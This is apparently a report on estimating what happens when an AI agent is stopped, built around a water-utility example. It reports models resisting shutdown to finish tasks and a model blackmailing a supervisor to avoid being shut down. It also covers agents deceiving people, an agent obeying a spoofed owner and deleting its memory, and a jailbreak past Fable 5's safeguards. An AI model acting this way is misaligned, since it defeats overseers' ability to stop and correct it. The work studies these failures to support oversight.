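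The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes without the agent. In one test on a small grid, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

Comparing the actual world with one in which the agent never acted, called the inaction baseline, solves this, since the customer eats the sushi in both. But it creates a different problem. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

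Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoided this by restarting the comparison at every step. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of additional goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The goals can be random. In one set of small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent most of the damage, although nobody had told the agent what counted as damage.

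Krakovna and colleagues (2018) define doing nothing as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step, so the baseline is a forecast of what follows a very short stop. That outcome need not be good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say the baseline represents what happens by default rather than a safe course of action.

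The default of doing nothing can be harmful, depending on when it begins. Nothing happens if a driver takes his hands off the wheel of a parked car, but if he does it on a bend, the car leaves the road. The 2018 paper considers an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction at any moment would lead to a crash that spilled any coffee in the car. Because the coffee would have spilled anyway, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling it.

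Starting the comparison earlier does not always help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that takes over a moving car from a human, so inaction from the start would also end in a crash. The paper concludes that designing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem.

One remedy is to replace inaction with a sensible default, such as following the road. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a version of Turner and colleagues' method that makes the comparison with a designated baseline action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. For the manager, this means V(stop) should be the value of the handover she intends. That value depends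 on whether she cuts the agent's power at two o'clock, while the valve between the tanks is open; closes the valve and switches to local controls; or waits until half past three, when the agent will have closed the valve itself.

These experiments do not show that anyone could calculate V(stop) for a real utility. Krakovna and colleagues took the results of inaction from a perfect simulator of a tiny grid world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a more complex test environment, has chaotic dynamics, so inaction can lead to many different states. The researchers therefore had to compare distributions of outcomes. A manager would also have to compare distributions, but with a much poorer model.

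### Never having started and stopping now

The remark "we managed before we had the agent" relies on a different baseline from the one she needs. Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline as the world in which the AI never turns on. They imagine that the activation signal must pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, and ask how the world would differ if the signal were blocked. If the utility's agent had never turned on, three practised schedulers would still work there and the tanks would be fuller.

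Stopping now is what *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, calls the future inaction baseline, in which the agent takes no further actions from the present moment. The difference between the two baselines is what the utility lost or gained by using the agent and can't reverse by switching it off:

$$V(\text{continue}) - V(\text{never}) = \big[V(\text{stop}) - V(\text{never})\big] - D$$

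Suppose the utility's outcome over the next month would be worth 100 units if it had never installed the agent, 90 if it keeps the agent running, and 70 if it stops the agent tonight. Installing the agent was a mistake that leaves the utility 10 units worse off, but stopping it would leave the utility another 20 units worse off. So evidence that an agent has done harm does not show that stopping it would help. Over five years, stopping might turn out better than continuing, because the utility could hire and train new schedulers.

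This gap can also widen without anyone noticing. If the agent lowers the tanks by a few centimetres each week, a comparison that restarts weekly shows only a small change each time, because the baseline already includes the earlier reductions. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) found a related flaw in step-by-step baselines. In their example, an agent on its way to the shops leaves the front door open, so the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can receive a penalty when it opens the door, but after that the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by going back to close the door. They recommend running the baseline from the beginning, which brings back the problem of the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues consider neither choice satisfactory.

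### When obeying a shutdown instruction protects the user

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) examine when a human is safe with a system that she can tell to shut down. In their model, the system acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown, the system responds, and the human receives a utility U, where zero is neutral. Unlike the off-switch game, an earlier model of the same situation, their model does not assume that the human is even roughly rational.

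A system is called shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. H = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown, S = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created shut down, and U<sub>S=0</sub> is the utility if they shut down.

| Condition | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | $P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$ | If the human requests a shutdown, it happens |
| Vigilance | $E[U \mid \text{info}] < E[U_{S=0} \mid \text{info}] \Rightarrow H=0$ | The human requests a shutdown whenever it has the higher expected utility, given what she can observe |
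| Caution | $E[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$ | A shutdown is on average no worse than neutral |

If a system is obedient and cautious and the human overseeing it is vigilant, its expected utility for the user is provably at least zero. Whenever shutting down would be better, the human requests it and the system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The user therefore does at least as well, on average, as if the system always shut down, and the caution condition means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

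A system can obey a stop command without anyone knowing how good the outcome will be, but it does need to know what a shutdown is. Carey and Everitt say that shutting down a simple system means pulling the plug, but that a sudden switch-off may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network and ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. The utility's agent would therefore need to know to close the valve first.

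Vigilance requires more knowledge, but less than the sceptic supposes. To be vigilant, the manager must request a stop whenever the expected value of D, given her information, is positive. She only needs to know whether that value is positive, and vigilance allows her to request too many stops. A manager who knows nothing can be vigilant by always requesting a stop. Knowing more about what the agent will do lets her request fewer.

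A sincere belief that the agent is harmless does not make her vigilant, because the expectation depends on how the agent actually behaves. If odd pumping hours usually mean a fault worth stopping, she must stop the agent when she sees them to be vigilant, even if she thinks they look clever. The system must also not impair her judgment. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot, trained to prolong conversations, that might manipulate its user into staying.

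Caution concerns V(stop) directly. Carey and Everitt add it because a system could be obedient, keep its user well informed and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. The utility's agent would do this if it kept the tanks low. Without caution, the proof guarantees only that the user does no worse than she would by shutting the system down, and the outcome of shutting it down may be very bad.

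To check this condition, someone has to know how stops would turn out on average and choose the neutral level. If neutral means the utility as it was before the agent came, the loss of two schedulers may be enough to fail the condition, but if it means that every customer has safe water, the utility may pass. Because the condition uses an average, an agent that is harmless to stop for twenty-two hours a day could meet it even if stopping the agent during the other two hours would cause a flood.

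Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on what the human truly values, and that if designers could specify those values, they could simply build a system to pursue them. They therefore propose approximations. For vigilance, a system might explain the consequences of its plans, or AI advisers might debate them in front of the user. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and similar penalties, which favour small or reversible effects. However, these penalties depend on a choice of baseline, and they are least helpful for tasks like driving, where a badly timed stop does the most harm.

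The utility can take many precautions itself without understanding the agent. It can forbid the agent to let the tanks fall below a day's supply, keep two people in practice at scheduling, and make every valve close automatically after an hour. It would lose part of its savings on electricity, and it would have to take these precautions before the night the manager wants to stop the agent.

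## Laboratory experiments on AI systems facing shutdown

The utility's precautions limit the damage from a stop, but they depend on the agent stopping when the manager tells it to. Carey and Everitt call this obedience, and it is the easiest of their conditions to test in a laboratory. A researcher gives a model a task, tells it partway through to shut down, and records what it does. The manager can use such results to predict her own agent's reaction only if reactions are similar across settings.

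### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Schlatter and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2025 and revised it in January 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a critical review of arguments about shutdown, describes the method. Thirteen models had to fetch and solve a series of maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

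OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When Schlatter and colleagues changed the instructions so that the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the researchers added that the models should comply even if this interfered with the task, and to 2 per cent only when they added that shutdown had priority over any other instruction.

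A forecast of how an agent will react to shutdown has to specify the instructions it is working under, because a reader who saw only the first result would expect all three models to resist, while one who saw only the last would expect almost no resistance.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test to find out why models resist. They started with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to submit all its answers at the end, so shutting down when told to meant failing the task. With no advance instruction about shutdown, it complied immediately in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, all of which Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted as failures, the model often just tried to save its work or submit it early rather than sabotage the shutdown.

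Warning the model that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply raised its compliance rate to 84 per cent. The rate reached 100 per cent when the instructions also said that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply. It remained at 100 per cent when the model was going to be wiped and replaced by a newer one, a threat that should provoke any drive to survive. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

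Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to finish a task under ambiguous instructions. Schlatter and colleagues largely agree, also tracing the behaviour to unfinished tasks, but the two groups got different results from clearer instructions. Schlatter's group never removed the resistance completely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried that group's wording in their own test and found that it did worse than theirs. They do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and even 1,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about three in a thousand.

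A commenter on the post objected that a model might see that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goals, but give more weight to a clear order. In that case, clear orders would prevent only the kinds of interference that someone had thought to forbid. One of the researchers replied that the results required only a narrow kind of reasoning, in which a shutdown would prevent the model from finishing a particular job. The commenter answered that this was the reasoning to worry about, because it applies to almost any job.

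The manager does not need to settle this dispute, because on either view an unfinished task triggers the resistance. Her agent's task never ends, since there is always more water to pump, so she can learn little from the perfect compliance after a completed task. The results with clear instructions are more useful, provided that the utility told the agent beforehand that an order to stop takes priority over the schedule.

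Thorstad gives four reasons not to generalise from Schlatter's experiment to situations in which an agent might cause a catastrophe: the experiment involved no significant harm; it was a single study of a single task; the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4; and DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated it. The last reason does not apply to Grok 4, which DeepMind did not test. These reasons also cast doubt on any optimistic forecast based on the experiment, because a test with nothing important at stake cannot show that an agent would stop when the stakes were high.

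### More tasks, wordings and moments

The objection about a single task is somewhat weaker now than when Thorstad wrote. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted an order to stop, and recorded how a model responded. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions of developers working with an agent. They tested seven models with six wordings of the order and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator.

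The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions. Failure rates for individual models varied much more. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9 per cent of trials on SWE-bench but 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed most often on SWE-bench, but less often than Qwen in the other two settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3 per cent of trials in any setting.

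The wording of the order also affected compliance. In the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain orders to stop. Kimi K3's rate of non-compliance reached 7.4 per cent when the order cited an emergency elsewhere in the company's systems. In all three settings, the models complied most often when they learned that the team that requested the task had cancelled it. Telling a model that its budget was nearly used up and that it must stop could have the opposite effect. After receiving this message, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

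Timing had opposite effects in different settings. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent at the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent at the end, partly because models more often claimed that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mostly because it became less likely to call the order suspicious. If the manager had tested her agent with only one wording, at one point in its work, she could not assume it would react the same way tonight.

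Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it did not comply at once. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was about 95 per cent or higher for the two benchmarks and 79 per cent for the developer sessions, close to the 81 per cent that the same two models gave to transcripts from real use. By this measure, the developer sessions were the most realistic of the three, but the estimates are only indirect evidence of what the tested models recognised.

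These percentages do not estimate how often agents in everyday use ignore an order to stop, because the experimenters chose the tasks, wording and timing, and everyday use has a different mix of all three. Estimating the real rate would require records of actual incidents, like those Perez analysed, or statistical methods for forecasting rare behaviour.

*ShutdownMod* also doesn't measure anything an agent does before the shutdown order arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would score as fully compliant. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and blackmailed him to make him cancel the shutdown.

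### Less contrived scenarios

In the blackmail experiment, the model was told about the planned shutdown and given a means of preventing it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, looked for misbehaviour in more ordinary situations. They used a language model to generate detailed workplace scenarios with message logs and working tools. Nobody in the scenarios asked for anything harmful, and the agent had at least one acceptable way to solve its problem. The researchers ran 21 models through these scenarios, and another model judged whether each had taken a risky action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data.

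The models took a risky action in 20.9 per cent of runs on average. They did so in 15.8 per cent of runs where the pressure came from a possible shutdown or restriction, compared with 26 per cent where the temptation was to save effort. Blackmail was rare, at 0.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models heavily on shutdown, so models may behave unusually well in these scenarios.

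An agent could deceive someone in one of these scenarios and still shut down when told to, so the 15.8 per cent does not measure how often agents refuse to stop. The scenarios were benign, but Chen and colleagues built into each one a fact that might tempt the agent to misbehave, so agents probably misbehave less often in ordinary use.

They also compared a model's answers about an action with its behaviour. When asked, GPT-4.1 judged the risky action ethical in 3.25 per cent of cases. It chose the action in 13.5 per cent of cases when also offered a safe alternative, and took it in 20 per cent when acting in the full scenario. The manager therefore has reason to put little weight on her agent's answer if she asks how it would react to being stopped.

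The models' reasoning was a better guide to what they would do. In the shutdown scenarios, they considered a risky action in 17.3 per cent of runs and took it in 15.8 per cent, or about nine in ten of the runs where they considered it. But an operator can use the reasoning this way only if she can read it before the agent acts.

### Agents that stop when they should not

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, storage and access to shared chat servers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. In one case, which Perez recounts, an agent shut down for a stranger.

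The stranger changed his display name to the owner's in a channel where he had already been talking to the agent. The agent detected that his user ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then used the same false name in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as its owner. It complied with his order to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of interactions with people.

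At the utility, a false order that arrived while the valve between the tanks was open would cause the same flood as a real one. If the agent also deleted its memory, the utility would lose much of the evidence about the odd pumping hours.

Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Before adding the signature check, they gave the models the same orders as plain text, with no way to check who sent them. They also planted forged orders in files and data that the models read while working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench tasks.

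| Model | Did not comply with a genuine order, signature check available | Did not comply with a genuine order, no check | Stopped on a forged order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
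| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that ignored the most genuine orders to stop seldom obeyed forged ones, while Gemini, which ignored few genuine orders, obeyed most of the forgeries. The samples of forged orders are small, so the exact ranking means little. A signature check made most models much more likely to obey genuine orders, but in the developer sessions about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was real.

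People can also stop an agent because they misread its behaviour. During the study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The manager at the utility could make the same mistake, since she too has noticed odd behaviour and does not know its cause.

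The researchers later set up a loop of this kind on purpose, and it lasted at least nine days. One agent created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Ending the conversation would not by itself remove that job.

Another agent, under pressure from a researcher, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It still replied whenever someone new wrote to it, because it had no way to turn off its own replies. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a model's decision to terminate does not prove that any process has permanently shut down. The manager should therefore confirm a stop by checking the pumps and the server rather than relying on the agent's last message.

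Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and a single example is enough to show that one exists. They did not try to estimate how common these failures are.

### Removing one agent from a group

These experiments all test how an agent reacts to being stopped. The manager also needs to know how other systems, including the supplier's software, would work without the agent. The nearest laboratory evidence comes from fault injection, in which engineers break part of a system to see how well the rest works. Netflix popularized a form of this, called chaos engineering, by causing failures in its own live service. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate agents built on language models.

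*PublicAgent* (2025) comes closest to testing the removal of an AI system. It describes a group of specialised agents that answer questions using public data, and compares the results when one is missing. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the group often failed completely (243 to 280 instances). Without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, the group still produced an answer, but a worse one. The effect of removing an agent therefore depended on its job, and an operator can find out what that job is without predicting the agent's behaviour.

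However, an agent missing from the start leaves no half-finished work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that by the time an agent fails, other agents may already have used data it produced. Repairs then have to be made in the right order, or they can cause further damage. The paper also argues that developers cannot write all the repair steps in advance, because they would have to anticipate every path the agent might take. In the utility's case, the supplier may have planned its purchases around a demand forecast that the agent sent an hour before it stopped.

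Other experiments take away an agent's tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested how two sizes of model, running in three kinds of agent software, performed when their tools failed. The average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no more of its normal performance than the smaller one. The kind of agent software seemed to matter more. Even with faults, the larger model had a completion rate of 91.1 per cent, so an agent may finish its run but do the job badly. If the supplier's software relies on the utility's agent as these agents relied on their tools, it too might keep running with poor results and no obvious sign of trouble.

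Isolating a faulty agent also makes it harder to tell when the agent has recovered. *MeshHeal* (2026), which deals with agents whose work deteriorates while they keep running, notes that once a group routes work around such an agent, the group gets no new evidence about its recovery. The manager would have the same difficulty deciding when to restart her agent.

Some work in this area has not yet measured what happens when an agent is stopped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends testing what happens when an agent crashes mid-task. It expects a coordinating program to catch the error and reassign the task, but reports no measurements. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disrupt messages, model calls and tool calls, and its developers are still working on faults in coordination.

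None of these studies measures the consequences of deliberately stopping an agent. A deliberate stop differs from a crash in ways that affect the outcome, because the operator can choose when to stop the agent, warn the other agents and arrange a replacement, and the agent may react to the order.

Researchers already have a suitable design for measuring the effects of stopping one agent in a group. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark for comparing methods of diagnosing faults, built from 275 controlled runs of five systems. It pairs runs that have a fault with fault-free runs on the same inputs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) also uses matched runs, to study communication failures between agents. An experimenter could run two copies of a group on the same inputs, stop an agent in only one copy, and compare the results. This would largely avoid Holland's problem that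 nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. Because the agents' output varies by chance, the experimenter would need many pairs of runs to get a reliable average.

Such an experiment would estimate D for the simulated group. We could learn much about the utility from it only if the simulation also included realistic tanks, customers, night staff and supplier's software. Any error in simulating these would carry over into the estimate.

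## Outages, bans and withdrawals of AI services

Outages, government bans and withdrawals have repeatedly cut people off from AI systems, sometimes within hours. Researchers can study how real customers and staff respond, without having to simulate their behavior. They can treat such an event as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that lets them compare people who lost a service with people who kept it.

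### How the comparison works

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose thirty water utilities schedule their pumps with the same supplier's model, and the model fails for a day. Their electricity costs rise by an average of £900 compared with the day before. The weather may explain some of that, so a researcher also looks at similar utilities that do not use the model, and finds that their costs rose by £300. The estimated effect of the outage is the remaining £600:

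$$\text{effect} = \big(Y^{\text{lost}}_{\text{during}} - Y^{\text{lost}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(Y^{\text{kept}}_{\text{during}} - Y^{\text{kept}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

Y is the average outcome, here the cost of electricity, for either the utilities that lost the model or those that kept working as usual. The method assumes that without the outage both groups' costs would have risen by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, for the reason Holland gave, but researchers can check whether the two groups' costs moved together in earlier weeks. The assumption fails if the outage and the extra cost have a common cause. For example, if the model crashed because a heatwave made all thirty utilities send it more requests than usual, their costs would have been high that day even without the outage.

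An outage also differs from the stop the manager is considering because it usually interrupts a system that was working normally. Its effects therefore show what people lose when a working system disappears. She wants to stop her agent because it may be faulty, and if it is, stopping it would also prevent harm. Outages can help her estimate the £6,000 that stopping might cost, but they can't help her judge whether the agent is going to burn out a pump.

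### Italy's ban and the first outage studies

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe, using their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

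Their later version, from 2024, covered more programmers and did not repeat the earlier finding of a halving. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as finding that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italians' output, and that less experienced programmers did better without it. Both versions count Italians who reached ChatGPT through a foreign server as having lost it, so the comparison understates the effect of a complete loss.

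In a 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, and that the drop was larger for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, although data on total trading cannot show who they were.

These studies cover a period when people depended less on AI. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and people used it by typing questions and reading the answers. Someone who loses a system like that can usually keep working, but more slowly.

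### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a much larger record, with 5,868 outages and other disruptions at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 709 affected services that programmers use and lasted between one hour and a day. Wu compared them with the activity of people who run automatic trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared ledger that anyone can read. Ethereum records both the release of a new trading program and every trade the program makes. Wu could therefore separate the need for AI to write a program from the need for AI to run one, which total trading volume combines.

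The table gives the estimated effect of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on the number of addresses releasing a new trading program. An address is an account on the blockchain, and one trader may have several. A value of 1 means the usual rate.

| | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses releasing a new program | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
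| 95% confidence interval | 0.49–0.92 | 0.57–1.17 | 0.51–0.86 | 0.90–1.69 |

Releases fell by a third on the day of the disruption and again two days later. Wu attributes the second dip to the time it takes to write and test a program, because an interruption early in the work delays a release that was still days away. If so, the rise on the third day would be delayed work coming out, though that estimate is also compatible with no change. Over the four days, there were about 15 per cent fewer releases, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The same traders released other kinds of program at close to their normal rate, which makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation.

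Trading programs that were already running mostly kept trading. During outages at all the AI companies in the record, trades that exploit price differences between exchanges ran at 99% of their usual rate. A program has to act within milliseconds to win these trades, and a call to a language model takes seconds, so the winning programs cannot be waiting for a model's response.

Some results do not fit this account. On Base, a second blockchain, releases of trading programs did not change during outages when all the companies' outage hours were pooled. Liquidations, in which a program repays part of someone's debt in exchange for their collateral at a discount, fell to between about a fifth and a half of their usual rate during outages. They depend on sudden price movements, which may have been rarer at those times, but Wu does not settle why they fell. The heatwave problem may also apply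 here. Overload accounts for 19 per cent of the disruptions with a stated cause, and an overloaded service suggests that its users were having an unusual day. Outsiders cannot check this for most disruptions, because 95 per cent of the companies' reports give no root cause.

The useful distinction for a utility is between using AI to write software and using it to run equipment. If engineers had used an AI system to write an ordinary pump-control program, they could lose the AI for a week and the pumps would follow the program as before. The manager's agent issues the commands itself, so the traders' experience gives her no reason to think an outage would be harmless. But she can read the configuration to find out which of the utility's processes call a model while they run and which were only written with a model's help.

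### Four days without a language model

Blockchain records show what people released, but not how they coped. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users of language models in South Korea who were asked to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher.

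They postponed tasks until the study was over, abandoned some, and accepted lower quality in others. Some asked colleagues instead, and two found them more helpful than the model. Several said they understood their work better when they had to do it all themselves. Participants often underestimated how long their tasks would take without the model, which is the most important finding for forecasting. One became nervous about how slowly the work was going, and rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. If people misjudge this about their own daily work, the utility's one remaining scheduler may also give the manager too low an estimate of how long a full night's plan would take him.

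The study is small and nobody in it faced a real emergency. The participants had volunteered, could leave when they liked, and knew when the models would come back. One said she would not have taken part if a programming assignment had been due that week. People who agree to such a study will tend to be those who can do without the model for four days, which would bias the sample.

Short losses of service are also a poor guide to long ones, because people can postpone work until the service returns. Someone who puts off a report until Friday is barely affected if the service returns on Thursday, but if it never returns, they have to write the report without it or not at all. But a permanent loss also gives people a reason to find a replacement or relearn a skill, which few would bother to do for four days. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for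 several months and stayed faster even when it was down, apparently because they had learned from it. Frimpong, by contrast, expects that withdrawing a system leaves people without the skills it displaced. The outcome may depend on whether people keep practising the job while using the system, as they do when an assistant suggests replies but not when an agent does the scheduling for them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

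On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners working on cyber-defence. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify weaknesses in software.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon took its findings to the administration on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

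The directive barred only foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Perez notes that the directive has not been published and its legal basis has not been stated, so accounts of its contents come from the company and the press. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), everyone lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

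The stop reached everyone because of a gap in the company's system of user accounts. A rehearsal could have exposed that gap without anyone having to predict the model's behaviour. The utility could look for similar gaps by trying, on a quiet afternoon, to revoke only the agent's access to the electricity market. If that also cuts off the pumps, the utility will know that its narrowest stop affects more than it appears to.

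The stop affected users differently. am.ee (2026), an Estonian technology site, relays Anthropic's notice to developers. New sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed. By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central's *Grounded*, the error message was directing that software to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout.

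An error visibly stops the work, whereas an automatic replacement keeps it going with a different model. Some intermediaries do both. LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to many models, attributes its own suspension of Fable 5 to a usage-policy matter in an undated notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*. Customers who asked for Fable 5 by name received an error, but when the service chose the model for them, it skipped Fable 5. The replacement hardly matters for a chat about holiday plans. But if the utility's supplier did the same, the manager might believe she had stopped a suspect agent when another model, which nobody had tested on the pumps, was already running them.

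On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, though customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services regained access to it a little later.

Fable 5 returned with a different filter and price, so customers who had planned around the original ones had to adjust. Anthropic had trained the new filter to block the reported technique, which it did more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Before the withdrawal, several paid plans were to include Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June. Afterwards, subscribers were to have limited use until 7 July and then pay separately. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the limited-use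 period to 12 July after complaints.

### What developers lost

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured how the withdrawal of Fable 5 affected programmers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The study compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the withdrawal with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the project accepted within seven days.

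Because access disappeared and then returned, Hua could check for a change in both directions. The model behind the estimate is

$$A_{it} = u_i + v_t + b_{\text{pre}}\,\text{Pre}_{it} + b_{\text{first}}\,\text{First}_{it} + b_{\text{back}}\,\text{Back}_{it} + e_{it}$$

A is 1 if the project accepted the change that developer i proposed on day t, and 0 if it did not. The term u accounts for lasting differences between developers, v for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and e for chance. Pre, First and Back mark changes that Fable 5 users proposed before its release, during its first three days and after its return. The suspension is the baseline, so the average of b<sub>first</sub> and b<sub>back</sub> estimates how much access to Fable 5 changed the chance of acceptance. An unrelated event could produce the same pattern only if it began to affect these users when the model was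 suspended and stopped when it returned.

The sudden loss of Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the world, had no clear effect on how much work these developers finished. The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with the model than without it (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher). The number of changes each developer proposed per day also stayed about the same, at 4.8 before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

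The obvious reason is that they had another model to use. Of their proposals during the suspension that specified a model, three-quarters specified Opus 4.8. It scored 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 80.0 per cent for Fable 5. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can also do. The gap was smaller for some other kinds of work. On a set of business cases, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 88.0 per cent and Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and smaller model, 88.4 per cent.

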